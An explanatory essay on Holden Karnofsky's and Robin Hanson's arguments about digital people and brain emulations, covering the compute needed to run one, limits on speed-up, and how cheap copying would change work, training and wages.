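# Would digital people be a bigger deal than AI? The argument from speed, copying and scale

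## What are digital people, and what has been claimed about them?

Digital people are hypothetical persons who would exist as software. Nobody can make one now. They would have at least the abilities of people today, and writers usually assume that their lives would matter morally in the same way. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (July 2021) that they would transform the economy, the study of human behaviour and the long-run future of civilisation. He drew much of his inspiration from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had been working out the consequences of such a technology since the 1990s.

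On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky explained digital people with an example from video games. Each year's edition of an American football game had a slightly more lifelike version of the player Jerry Rice. If the character kept improving until it did everything just as the real Rice would, on and off the field, it would be a digital person.

### Who is answering the email?

A digital person, whose mind is software, could have an office job answering email. She sits in a virtual office with a virtual keyboard and a virtual monitor that shows a web browser. When a client's message arrives over the ordinary internet, the software that runs the office turns it into the signals that eyes would send on seeing a screen. Her mind takes these in and sends out the signals that would move a hand. Her virtual fingers type a reply, which goes out over the same internet.

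This case comes from Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, a companion to the main post. He notes that the office can be crude, since a plain room with a working computer is enough for most remote work. The worker could also make video calls, in which the software would send a virtual face and voice, or control a robot that has cameras for eyes. To the client, she is like any colleague he never meets in person.

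A digital person might be an emulation, a simulation of a particular human brain made from a scan. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) described how researchers could make one without understanding thought. They would first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the brain model should give the same sort of outputs as the original for the same inputs. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, as long as she knows the language it is written in.

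A digital person could also be a new design, with no human original. Karnofsky gives two conditions for this wider category, neither of which involves a brain scan. The entity must have moral value and human rights, as other people do, and it must deal with its surroundings with at least as much skill and ingenuity as people today. He thinks digital people are reasonably likely to be quite different from present-day humans when they first become possible, or soon after, but he concentrates on emulations because they are easiest to imagine.

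An AI system could also read the message and write an equally good reply while having no experiences and no moral value, so it would meet only the condition on skill. Karnofsky allows for a world in which no system has both properties, with very capable AI systems that have no moral value and conscious digital beings that can do very little. He thinks most of his argument would still apply there if one treats a team of both as the "digital person".

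The client cannot tell from the reply which of these wrote it. The two categories, AI and digital people, can also overlap. An AI system with human-level skill whose experiences mattered would meet both of Karnofsky's conditions, making it a digital person of new design. Whether any AI system has experiences, or ever will, is an open question; the thesis of the book *AI and Consciousness* is that we don't know. "AI without moral status" is therefore a stipulation, not a description of any particular system. Karnofsky does keep the categories separate in a later post, *Transformative AI issues not just misalignment*, which lists AI systems and digital people as two possible new forms of intelligent life.

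### From Hanson to Karnofsky

In a 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson supposed that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people will ever face, which was his impression after nine years of AI research. Computers might then match the brain's raw power well before anybody could write software to match its intelligence, and copying the brain's own software would be a short cut. Hanson thought that most views of the future become too vague to analyse, but that this one seemed an exception because he could apply ordinary economics to a worker who can be in a million places at once. The population of "uploads", his word at the time, could grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them. Wages would fall and total wealth would rise. If politicians felt forced to act, he advised them to tax uploads and copies rather than forbid them.

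In the essay's scenario, the upload era ends once human-level AI becomes available at a competitive cost, or once people learn enough about brains to redesign them substantially. Many of the era's consequences may no longer apply after that.

Hanson (2016) returned to the subject at book length in *The Age of Em*. "Em" is his later word for an emulation. He assumes that emulations are cheap to make, then repeatedly applies standard results from physics, computer science, economics and other fields until the details form a consistent world. In this world, ems crowd into a few dense, hot cities where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. Most are temporary copies that do one short task and then end. Wages are near subsistence, and the economy doubles every few weeks. The book also covers ems' religion, lawsuits and swearing.

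His conclusions depend on many assumptions. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulated brain beyond a limited set of tweaks. He also estimates, from the rate of progress as he saw it, that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrive. In his scenario, em labour stays in demand for a substantial period because of this gap.

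Karnofsky's two posts of July 2021 have a looser aim. They belong to a series arguing that this could be the most important century of all time, and they use digital people as one concrete example of a technology after which humans as we know them would no longer be the main force. He calls *The Age of Em* unusual and fascinating, but he finds it "overly specific" in many places and doesn't expect the world it describes to have much in common with a real world of digital people. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a reader objected that a world with emulations is so far beyond our own that it is hard to speculate about or influence. Karnofsky broadly agreed. He replied that he had wanted to convey how different such a world would be, and that he claimed only that a few of its properties are fairly likely, such as the potential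 for settling space and for lock-in, a state of society so stable that it lasts for a very long time.

So a mistake in Hanson's account of em cities would weaken Karnofsky's argument very little, but critics also have less to check in Karnofsky's version.

Hanson and Karnofsky also differ over institutions. Hanson lets markets run, while the sample story in Karnofsky's FAQ relies on far-sighted regulators who grant digital people full legal rights from the start. Each digital person begins with a prepaid server contract lasting at least 100 years from the birth date of the biological original, and the server's owner may not significantly change anyone's surroundings without consent. Karnofsky says that he skewed this story towards optimism and that nothing else depends on it. He adds that with worse rules, the same technology could very quickly turn dystopian.

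### Bigger than what?

Karnofsky's title compares digital people with the Duplicator, an imaginary machine he described in *The Duplicator*, a post from earlier the same month. He borrowed the idea from *Calvin and Hobbes*, in which one boy walks into the machine and two identical boys walk out. Karnofsky's version can quickly copy any person. The copy is an adult with skills and memories intact, unlike an ordinary clone, which would start as a baby. It can start from the person's present state or an earlier one, and it functions normally. The machine can make any number of copies, though each has a noticeable cost.

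The thought experiment isolates copying from everything else an advanced technology might bring. Karnofsky says that much of today's economy revolves around making the most of people who are hard to replace and short of time. With the Duplicator, copies of Jennifer Doudna, who co-invented the gene-editing method CRISPR, could pursue the experiments that the original has no time for, while other copies took up physics or computer science. More minds would produce more ideas, and the proceeds would pay for more minds. Karnofsky concludes that the economy could double every year or every month, instead of every few decades. He ranks the Duplicator above warp drives and teleporters because such inventions come from minds.

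Digital people could be copied, as people could with the Duplicator, but they would also have several abilities that the Duplicator doesn't provide. They could run faster than a biological human, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster, or slow down to save money. Copying and variable speed together make temporary copies practical. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky describes a worker with a deadline who goes to sleep, wakes up in a pleasant hotel room and learns on a video call with herself that she is the copy. She is to write the first half of a report while the original writes the second. Afterward she can have a good dinner, fall asleep and cease to exist, while the original's life continues, or she can retire to a community of other copies who all run slowly. If she refuses both, she may stay at normal speed, but then neither she nor the original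 may ever make a temporary copy again. The cheap, slow retirement depends on variable speed, which the Duplicator lacks.

Whoever controls the software could also reset a digital person, or a whole community and its surroundings, to an earlier saved state. The Duplicator can do this only in a weak form, by starting a new copy from an earlier state of the person. Because the surroundings are software too, whoever controls them decides what the people inside see, hear and can do.

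| | People today | Copies from the Duplicator | Digital people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant adult copies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can run faster or slower | No | No | Yes |
| Return to an earlier state | No | Only by making a new copy | Yes, surroundings included |
| Surroundings under full control | No | No | Yes |
| Human body | Yes | Yes | No, though they could operate robots |

The last row is the only one where digital people fall short, and Karnofsky thinks this is a minor matter. They might be poor substitutes in jobs that need physical ability or personal contact, but they could design computers and direct the robots that mine the metal, run the factories and build the solar panels. That would be enough to increase the supply of computers, and so the number of digital people.

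The claim in the title is fairly modest. If lacking a body matters as little as Karnofsky says, digital people would be a bigger deal than the Duplicator, because they would have all its powers and several more. The contestable questions are whether copying people would have the enormous effects he expects, and how much speed and control would add.

### How AI comes into it

Karnofsky sees no good way to forecast when neuroscientists will understand the brain well enough to start on emulation, but says they seem nowhere near it today. He still thinks digital people could arrive within a few decades because of AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he describes AI systems that could do everything humans now do to advance science and technology. He calls this PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) and expects it could quickly lead to something like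 digital people.

In Karnofsky's account, AI comes first and does the research that makes digital people possible, whereas in Hanson's, emulations come first and human-level AI later ends their era.

If advanced AI arrives before digital people, it may leave less for them to add. Karnofsky writes that PASTA systems could copy themselves, make temporary copies and run at different speeds, which gives them all the tools for a productivity explosion that he had earlier described for digital people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* asked how digital people would fit into an economy that had already used powerful AI for a couple of decades, and suspected that fairly narrow AI would by then be doing much of the work that digital people were supposed to excel at. If so, the case for their importance has to rest on what AI cannot supply. Karnofsky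 also says that thinking about digital people helps one form intuitions about how productive advanced AI could be, which is useful whether or not anyone ever builds a digital person.

### The argument, step by step

Karnofsky doesn't number his steps, but his argument can be written as a numbered list without losing much. He assumes the first four steps and argues for the rest. The question in brackets after each step tests it.

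1. *Assumed:* digital people are possible, and someone will eventually make them. Karnofsky would bet on this, while granting that they may turn out to be impossible. (How close is the technology?)
2. *Assumed:* they can do most of the things humans can, including work that affects the physical world. (What would copying do to work and wages?)
3. *Assumed:* they are conscious and have human rights. (Does the argument need digital people to be conscious?)
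4. *Assumed:* being software, they are easy to copy, can run at different speeds and can live in virtual surroundings. (How fast could a digital person run? How many digital people could there be?)
5. *Argued:* copying and speed would raise productivity and growth to levels without precedent. (Would the economy grow explosively?)
6. *Argued:* social science would improve greatly, because copies allow clean comparisons. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy practise it for several years, perhaps at high speed, and then look at the result. (How would society and government change?)
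7. *Argued:* control over virtual surroundings could free people from disease, poverty and violence, or expose them to almost unlimited control by somebody else. (How would society and government change?)
8. *Argued:* a growing population would need more energy and metal than the solar system could provide, and digital people could settle wherever computers run. (How many digital people could there be?)
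9. *Argued:* lock-in becomes possible. Citizens need not age or die, and a ruler could program their world to reset itself whenever power was about to change hands. (How would society and government change?)
10. *Conclusion:* digital people would change the world even more than the Duplicator, for much better or much worse, and their early years could settle irreversibly which it is. (Would digital people matter more than AI? What does the evidence support?)

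The assumption about rights is best read as a claim about what others would owe digital people. Karnofsky words it better in his summary table, where he writes that they "should have" human rights, which leaves open whether they would get them. If the assumption were a forecast about law, it would rule out dangers he warns of, such as server owners who abuse copies and a government that repeals basic protections.

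The conclusions also depend on different kinds of mind. The growth argument works with any skilled mind that is cheap to copy, so AI is a close rival to digital people there. The argument about social science requires minds that resemble ours, so an emulation would work but a digital person of very alien design might not. Consciousness matters most where the welfare of digital people is at stake, as in the hope of a virtual world without disease or the fear of one with a permanent tyrant. Karnofsky expects similar consequences from any other technology that made it possible both to duplicate human minds and to exert extreme control over what they experience.

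## How fast could a digital person run?

How fast a digital person could run depends first on how much computing power she needs at ordinary human speed. On a computer with a thousand times that much, she could live through 1,000 subjective seconds in each calendar second, a speed-up factor of 1,000, provided that the chips can share the work efficiently.

### The hardware for one person

Researchers usually measure the computing power needed to match a human brain in FLOP/s, the number of additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions (floating-point operations) per second. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under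 10%. Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* takes 10^22 as Carlsmith's high-end figure. A computer with 10^14 FLOP/s cost about $10,000 in 2021. At that price, the hardware for one digital person would cost about $100,000 at 10^15 FLOP/s and $1 trillion at 10^22.

Carlsmith used several methods to estimate how much computing power it would take to match the brain. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible by this method. Another starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. He also looked for an upper limit by combining the brain's energy budget with Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

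The range is wide because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the computation required by the main neuron models. The simplest common one, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats a neuron as a leaky store of charge that fires when it reaches a threshold. It takes about 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, or between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain's 86 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the channels that let charged particles through the cell membrane, can take over a thousand operations per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. These figures exclude synapses, the junctions between neurons. Modellers can also split each neuron into compartments, which multiplies the computation required. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom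 gave estimates from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

Carlsmith was also asking about task performance, which is easier to achieve than emulation. A program might do a lawyer's work as well as she does without reproducing anything in her brain. An emulation has to reproduce what her brain does, so his best guess fits a digital person of new design better than a copy of a particular person.

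This uncertainty applies equally to speed. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If running a digital person at human speed takes 10^15 FLOP/s, El Capitan can do enough arithmetic to run her 1,500 times faster. If it takes 10^22 FLOP/s, one subjective second would take nearly two hours.

Memory is a harder constraint than arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, which matches Carlsmith's best guess for a whole person. But it has only 80 gigabytes of memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so storing them at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, or 1,250 H100s. One byte may be far too little. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store his synaptic weights, the numbers that record how strong each connection is. He didn't have that much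 memory, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the size of a human brain, on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that never change. Even with these simplifications, the model needs at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together have about 2,650 terabytes of memory. To save space, the program regenerates synapses from a random seed when it needs them, which works because statistical rules determine the connections. A real person's synapses hold what she has learned, and no short set of rules would reproduce them, so an emulation would have to store them.

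The LineShine run also shows how poorly FLOP/s predict performance. On 18,432 nodes, the simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' theoretical peak. Feng and colleagues say that memory is the main limit on delivering signals to neurons, because the program has to fetch scattered data and then does very little arithmetic on each piece.

### The case for a million

Hanson argues that the cost of running an emulation should be nearly proportional to its speed over a very wide range. Billions of slow brain cells work at once, so many chips can share the job. Running a person twice as fast takes twice as many chips, each simulating half as much of the brain. In *Scales*, a part of *The Age of Em*, he gives two estimates of the "top cheap" speed, his term for the highest speed at which cost stays nearly proportional to speed.

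His first estimate compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If signal delay is the limit, and the artificial brain is no bigger than a human one, a digital person could run faster by the same factor.

The second estimate compares the reaction times of neurons and circuits. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits Hanson cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 circuit cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than the brain.

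Both estimates assume hardware very different from today's computers. A machine that fills a hall 100 metres across is several hundred times longer than a brain, so its signals have to travel several hundred times further, which cuts Hanson's lower figure from a million to about 2,000. Ordinary processors are also far slower than the fastest single circuits. At three billion cycles per second, 10,000 cycles give a speed-up of about 6,000. Hanson adds that the top cheap speed would be lower if energy and cooling were expensive.

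### Why more chips may not help

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, limits how much extra processors can speed up a job. They shorten only the part that doesn't have to run in sequence. If 1% of the job is sequential, even a million processors can't finish it more than 100 times faster than one could. A digital person's speed is therefore limited by how long the sequential work in each subjective second takes. If it takes a millisecond, she can't run more than 1,000 times faster than real time, however many chips she has.

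Communication between neurons creates this kind of work. Simulations often advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so a subjective second takes 10,000 steps, and each must wait for the one before. Suppose the chips have to exchange signals after every step. On LineShine, a message takes about 1.07 microseconds to make one network hop. Ten thousand hops take 10.7 milliseconds, so the speed-up factor could not exceed about 93, even if the computing took no time.

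Defenders of the proportional-cost claim reply that brain signals are slow. A signal that takes several milliseconds to cross the brain doesn't have to reach a distant chip by the next step. Feng and colleagues designed their software to use these delays. Signals in their simulation are delayed by about 76 steps on average, and the program sends them ahead of time while the processors do other work. This made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than standard communication methods did. If every message had 76 steps to spare, the ceiling in the example would rise from 93 to about 7,000. But some messages have only one, so the neurons that exchange them would have to be on the same chip or very close by.

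Data traffic may also grow faster than computation. In the worst case, every chip needs the activity of the entire brain. If we go from one chip to a thousand in order to run a thousand times faster, each chip must then take in a thousand times as much data per second. But brain signals are also local, so one could cut the brain into small cubes, one per chip, and let each exchange signals only with its six neighbours, which pass on anything meant for cubes further away. A cube with a thousandth of the volume has a hundredth of the surface, so at a thousand times the speed the traffic through each chip rises only tenfold, while the computation on each chip stays the same.

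The human-scale model falls between these two pictures. It runs as about 295,000 separate processes, each communicating with around 19,000 others on average. Quadrupling the nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the whole-brain simulation about 3.8 times faster, which is close to Hanson's proportional cost. A half-brain model scaled nearly as well up to 9,216 nodes, but doubling the nodes again made it only about 1.5 times faster, because the processors no longer had enough computing to do while messages were on their way.

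Another objection is that faster chips cost disproportionately more. A processor at double the clock speed uses more than double the energy, so people who want to save power often run their chips slowly. This doesn't affect Hanson's main claim, since adding chips requires no change in clock speed, but it does matter once a brain has been divided among as many chips as is useful. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that beyond the range where cost is proportional to speed, each extra 1% of speed costs more than 1%, and that the extra cost grows without limit as speed approaches some maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed.

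Measured speeds are much lower than any of these figures. Neuroscientists use a model of a small patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, as a standard test, and *Constructive community race* (2025) describes their competition to run it faster. SpiNNaker, a computer built for neural simulation, at first ran the model 20 times slower than real time and reached real time in 2019. *NeuroRing* (2026) lists a speed of four times biological on a cluster of 432 reprogrammable chips. Lindqvist and Podobas (2024), in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, ran the model 25% faster than real time on one such chip and found that the chip's own memory was the bottleneck. Another system, neuroAIx, reached 20 times biological speed, which *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes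 as a breakthrough.

Running the test model at twenty times biological speed is a modest result because the model has less than a millionth of the brain's neurons, although the researchers used far less hardware than a digital person would have. Given a working emulation, a speed-up of hundreds or low thousands of times seems a defensible estimate with foreseeable hardware. A million-fold speed-up would require a machine about as compact as a brain, with circuits far faster than ordinary processors, and nobody has built one.

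### Distance, bodies and waiting

The rest of the world would not speed up with her. Suppose a conversation feels natural as long as the delay is no longer than a human reaction time, about 0.1 seconds. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, that becomes 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between speakers about 15 kilometres apart. This is Hanson's limit for meetings in virtual reality, and one reason he expects fast workers to crowd into cities. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, which she would experience as more than two minutes of silence.

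A faster mind would need a smaller robot body, because short limbs naturally swing faster than long ones. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster can comfortably control a body about a thousandth as tall. In his 1994 essay, Hanson described a person sped up about 260 times, with a body 7 millimetres tall and the brain inside its skull. The body consumes around 16 watts, enough to make it glow in air, so such people might prefer to live under water to keep cool. Gravity would seem weaker to them, and they would need higher-pitched voices.

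The table extends the same arithmetic, starting from a person 1.8 metres tall and an experiment that takes six weeks.

| Speed-up factor | Reaction time | Greatest distance for natural conversation | Height of a matching body | Six-week experiment, as she experiences it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km | 1.8 m | 6 weeks |
| 260 | 0.4 milliseconds | 58 km | 7 mm | 30 years |
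| 1,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 15 km | 1.8 mm | 115 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 15 m | 0.002 mm | 115,000 years |

A digital person running at a million times human speed would need a body the size of a bacterium to match, so in practice they could live only in virtual surroundings, with others in the same building.

The last column matters most for science. However fast a scientist thinks, cells take the same time to divide and a metal part takes the same time to cool. Someone who runs 1,000 times faster than her laboratory could plan an experiment in minutes, but waiting for the result would feel like a lifetime. She could slow down or pause to avoid the boredom, but the result would arrive no sooner. Ordinary office work has the same problem. For the email worker, a client's one-hour delay in replying would feel like almost six weeks, and a computer program that runs for one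 second would seem to take 17 minutes.

In 1994 Hanson concluded that great speed might not be worth its cost at first, because most colleagues would still be biological and most physical processes would suit human speed. Speed would be more worthwhile once whole communities of digital people had settled on a faster standard. In *The Age of Em*, he describes a typical digital person as running at about 1,000 times human speed. At that pace she could still talk to everyone in her city, and she could finish a career before economic change made her job obsolete. If the economy doubled every month, she would experience about 80 years per doubling.

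### Running slowly

A digital person could also run slower than a human, which would save money up to a point. Slowing her down reduces the cost of computing, but her memories take up the same space at any speed. If computing at human speed costs *c* and memory costs *m*, then running her at *s* times human speed costs *cs* + *m*. Each halving of her speed saves less than the one before, and almost nothing once memory is most of the cost. Hanson therefore puts the slowest sensible speed at the point where the two costs are equal, which is *s* = *m*/*c*.

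*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports Hanson's estimate of the slowest speed at which a digital person could run. He combined hardware prices with estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity from Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts. His estimates ranged from one hundred-trillionth to one millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle speed, someone who had been running since the universe began would have experienced about a year. A thousand calendar years would pass in three subjective seconds, so retiring would amount to skipping to whatever comes next.

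These speeds are hard to reconcile with Carlsmith's best guess. If the computing for one person costs $100,000, a minimum speed of one ten-billionth of human speed implies that storing her whole mind costs a thousandth of a cent. Hanson's 1994 essay allowed 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, for a mind. Assuming disk storage costs $15 per terabyte, storing that much would cost nearly $1,900, which makes the slowest sensible speed about one-fiftieth of human speed. The extremely slow speeds make sense only if computing a mind costs far more than Carlsmith thinks likely, as it would at the trillion-dollar high end.

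The difference matters for temporary copies, whom Karnofsky and Hanson both expect to retire cheaply at slow speed. At one-fiftieth of human speed, a retiree would cost about 4% as much as a person at full speed, so a thousand retirees would cost as much as nearly forty workers. Fifty subjective years of retirement would also last 2,500 calendar years, and somebody would have to keep the computers running through whatever happened in that time.

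### One fast worker or a thousand copies?

Suppose a firm owns enough hardware to run 1,000 digital people at human speed. If the computing power needed is proportional to speed, the firm could use the same hardware to run one of them at 1,000 times human speed. Either way, it gets 1,000 subjective years of work per calendar year, so running digital people faster doesn't increase the amount of labour it gets from each unit of hardware.

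The LineShine results give a rough idea of how much work is lost in practice by running one copy faster instead of running more copies. LineShine's 18,432 nodes have enough memory for four copies of the brain model, or they can run one copy about 3.8 times as fast, which gets about 6% less work done.

The two options differ in other ways. A thousand copies need a thousand sets of memories, while the fast worker needs only one, which is an advantage if memory is the scarce resource. But Hanson expects minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries, which the fast worker would live through in a few months. The firm would then have to restart her from an earlier saved state, and she would lose what she had learned since. Each of the thousand copies would have aged by less than a year in the same period.

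A fast digital person's main advantage is in work that has to be done in sequence. If a project takes thirty years of thought and each step builds on the last, a thousand people can't finish it early by dividing it up, but one person running at 1,000 times human speed could finish it in about 11 days.

Karnofsky and Hanson disagree about how much speed would matter to the economy. In the final section of *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky writes that variable speed could give digital people a more dramatic effect on productivity than the Duplicator. He adds that it would improve coordination, because a team that fell behind on a project could run faster until it caught up. People could then attempt complicated plans that would otherwise fail when one part ran late. Hanson includes the idea that fast minds would greatly increase economic growth in his list of "myths"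 about growth. In his scenario, growth accelerates mainly because factories can produce workers as quickly as they produce other capital, and copying is enough for that.

Suppose a research project takes one person ten months, with nine spent thinking and one waiting for an experiment. A third of the thinking has to happen in sequence, but copies can split the rest. With 1,000 copies at human speed, the project takes about four months, with three for the sequential thinking, one for the experiment and a few hours for the shared thinking. One person at 1,000 times human speed needs only a month and a few hours, so the same hardware finishes the project almost four times as fast when used for speed instead of copies.

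If the work instead takes one month of thinking and nine of waiting, the copies finish in about nine months and ten days, and the fast worker finishes in nine months. Speed hardly helps, for the same reason that extra processors don't help with the sequential part of a program.

Hanson is therefore right about the quantity of labour, and probably about any economy whose growth depends on how fast factories can build more factories. Karnofsky's stronger claim holds for long, sequential thinking that rarely has to wait for the physical world, as in mathematics or software design. Hanson expects employers to pay for speed in such cases. In his blog post, he suggests that one very fast worker might write all of a large, intricate program, and that another might fill the top thousand management jobs in a big organisation, because one mind switching between tasks can coordinate them better than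 many minds that have to hold meetings.

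## What would copying do to work and wages?

Copying would make skilled work much cheaper, which would benefit employers and clients but may ruin the workers who sell it. A firm that wants another good lawyer today has to find someone who has spent years training. If the lawyer were a digital person, the firm would need only a computer and permission to copy her.

### Paying for training once

Suppose a firm pays $1 million to train a specialist and $20,000 a year to run her, and her skills stay useful for 20 years. (These figures are invented.) If the firm employs one specialist, training adds $50,000 a year to her cost. If it employs 10,000 copies of her, training adds $5 a year to the cost of each.

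At that price, the firm can afford to spend much more on training. It could make 100 copies of a recruit, spend $1 million training each one differently, and fill all 10,000 posts with copies of whoever did best. If that copy is 10% more productive than an ordinary trainee, the extra training more than pays for itself.

| | Training, per worker per year | Training and hardware, per worker per year | Cost of one ordinary year's work |
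| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One trainee, one worker | $50,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| One trainee, 10,000 copies | $5 | $20,005 | $20,005 |
| Best of 100 trainees, 10,000 copies | $500 | $20,500 | about $18,600 |

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson concludes that employers would want their trainees to vary a lot and their workers to vary very little. A trainee who turns out badly wastes one course of training, but if employers make 10,000 copies of the person they choose, every copy has that person's flaws.

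Carl Shulman takes the idea further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. Experimenters could also alter the emulation software to mimic drugs or brain surgery. He expects most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might raise productivity. Deleting copies would save significant money at this scale. Keeping the 99 losing trainees in the example running at full speed would add only about 1% to the firm's hardware bill, but a million experimental copies would cost $20 billion a year.

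Karnofsky describes a gentler version, in which people hold the contest among their own copies. Someone stuck on a problem makes hundreds of copies, each tries a different approach, and the most successful becomes the source of later copies.

A firm could also copy a whole team. The members of a good team already know each other's habits, so a firm opening fifty offices could staff them all with copies of the team from its best office. In 1994 Hanson called the result "team families". In his later book, he expects members of teams in mass employment to start together, socialise mostly with each other, and end or retire together.

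### Copies for an hour

In Hanson's scenario, temporary copies do most of the work. A copy typically starts the day rested, does a task that takes perhaps a subjective hour, and ends or retires by the close of the workday. Hanson estimates that using copies this way cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Time off could account for a saving of that size, because someone who works 12 hours of each subjective day needs hardware for all 24, while a copy who exists only during working hours needs it for 12.

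In a *Book Review* on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps for one full night and has her mind saved by the hospital the next morning. A copy operates until she is tired, finishes her current operation and ends, and a fresh copy takes the next patient, so nobody has to sleep again. Holidays work the same way. One person spends every day on holiday, and each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of her, who remember only holidays and are willing to work hard for the day.

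Shulman would choose the saved moment even more carefully, when the digital person is most alert and has the relevant information fresh in mind. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

Temporary copies can also keep secrets. An auditor's copy could read a firm's private files, report only whether anything is wrong, and then end. Hanson suggests using such copies in counselling and law enforcement too.

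The drawback is that temporary copies don't build up experience. When a reader suggested switching off each worker as soon as the task was done, Hanson replied on Econlib that in many jobs people learn usefully over time about customers, tools and suppliers. The method therefore suits surgery better than account management. The email worker could use temporary copies to clear a backlog, but unless she left very good notes, a client with a long-running problem would have to explain it again to each copy.

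### Ten thousand of the same person

Copies of one person also share her blind spots. Suppose a lawyer overlooks a certain kind of error in one contract out of ten. Three lawyers who err independently at that rate would all miss it in one contract out of a thousand. Three fresh copies of the same lawyer might all miss it in the same tenth of contracts, so the second and third readings would add almost nothing.

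Hanson accepted in 1994 that a large family of copies might do badly in jobs that reward creativity. He thought uniformity could be an advantage in contract law, because a client who has dealt with one copy knows what to expect from the others. He also expected someone with a million copies to try hard to be different from them, and cited the claim that identical twins who live together differ more than those who grow up apart.

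A copy who wants to be different still has to live a different life to gain different knowledge. Karnofsky imagines copies of the singer Beyoncé who specialise in different genres and live in different ways so that their albums differ. That would probably work, but it would take years for each copy and lose part of the advantage of training only once.

After a few years, the firm's 10,000 specialists have each adapted to their own clients, and nobody knows how to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the firm restarts them all from a single template, it loses most of that learning. Even the copy who is best on average may be much worse at each task than the copy who specialises in it. Hanson makes this objection to Shulman's scheme in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*.

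Copies would also have to spend time coordinating. Karnofsky suggests that copies of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, could work at every level of the company and decide as he would. But each copy would know only what Pichai knew when the copy was made, plus what that copy had learned since. Two copies with the same personality could still promise the same engineers to different projects, so they would need meetings. Hanson points out in his reply to Shulman that people with identical values can coordinate badly.

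### Would a copy do what the original planned?

The discussion so far has assumed that every copy does what the original intended. A copy starts with the original's values, but their interests differ immediately because the original keeps the house and the marriage while the copy gets the task.

Karnofsky discusses in a footnote why a copy might cooperate with an experiment. She might do so because she believes in the project, gets a pleasant retirement afterwards, or regards herself and the original as the same person, or at least cares a lot about someone so similar. The original can estimate beforehand how likely the copy is to cooperate by asking herself whether she would go through with it, because the copy will begin in the same state of mind.

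That test is only as reliable as people's knowledge of themselves, because someone who agrees in the evening hasn't yet experienced waking up as the copy. But Shulman expects employers to check by putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations before relying on them.

Whether a copy would agree to end depends on what she thinks ending is. Hanson expects people in his scenario to see it as choosing not to remember part of their life, like forgetting a drunken party. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a traveller whose body is destroyed while an exact copy appears elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that he dies. But the traveller has a successor, as Shulman notes. A temporary copy who ends leaves no successor who remembers her afternoon, because the original shares her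 memories only up to that morning, when the copy was made.

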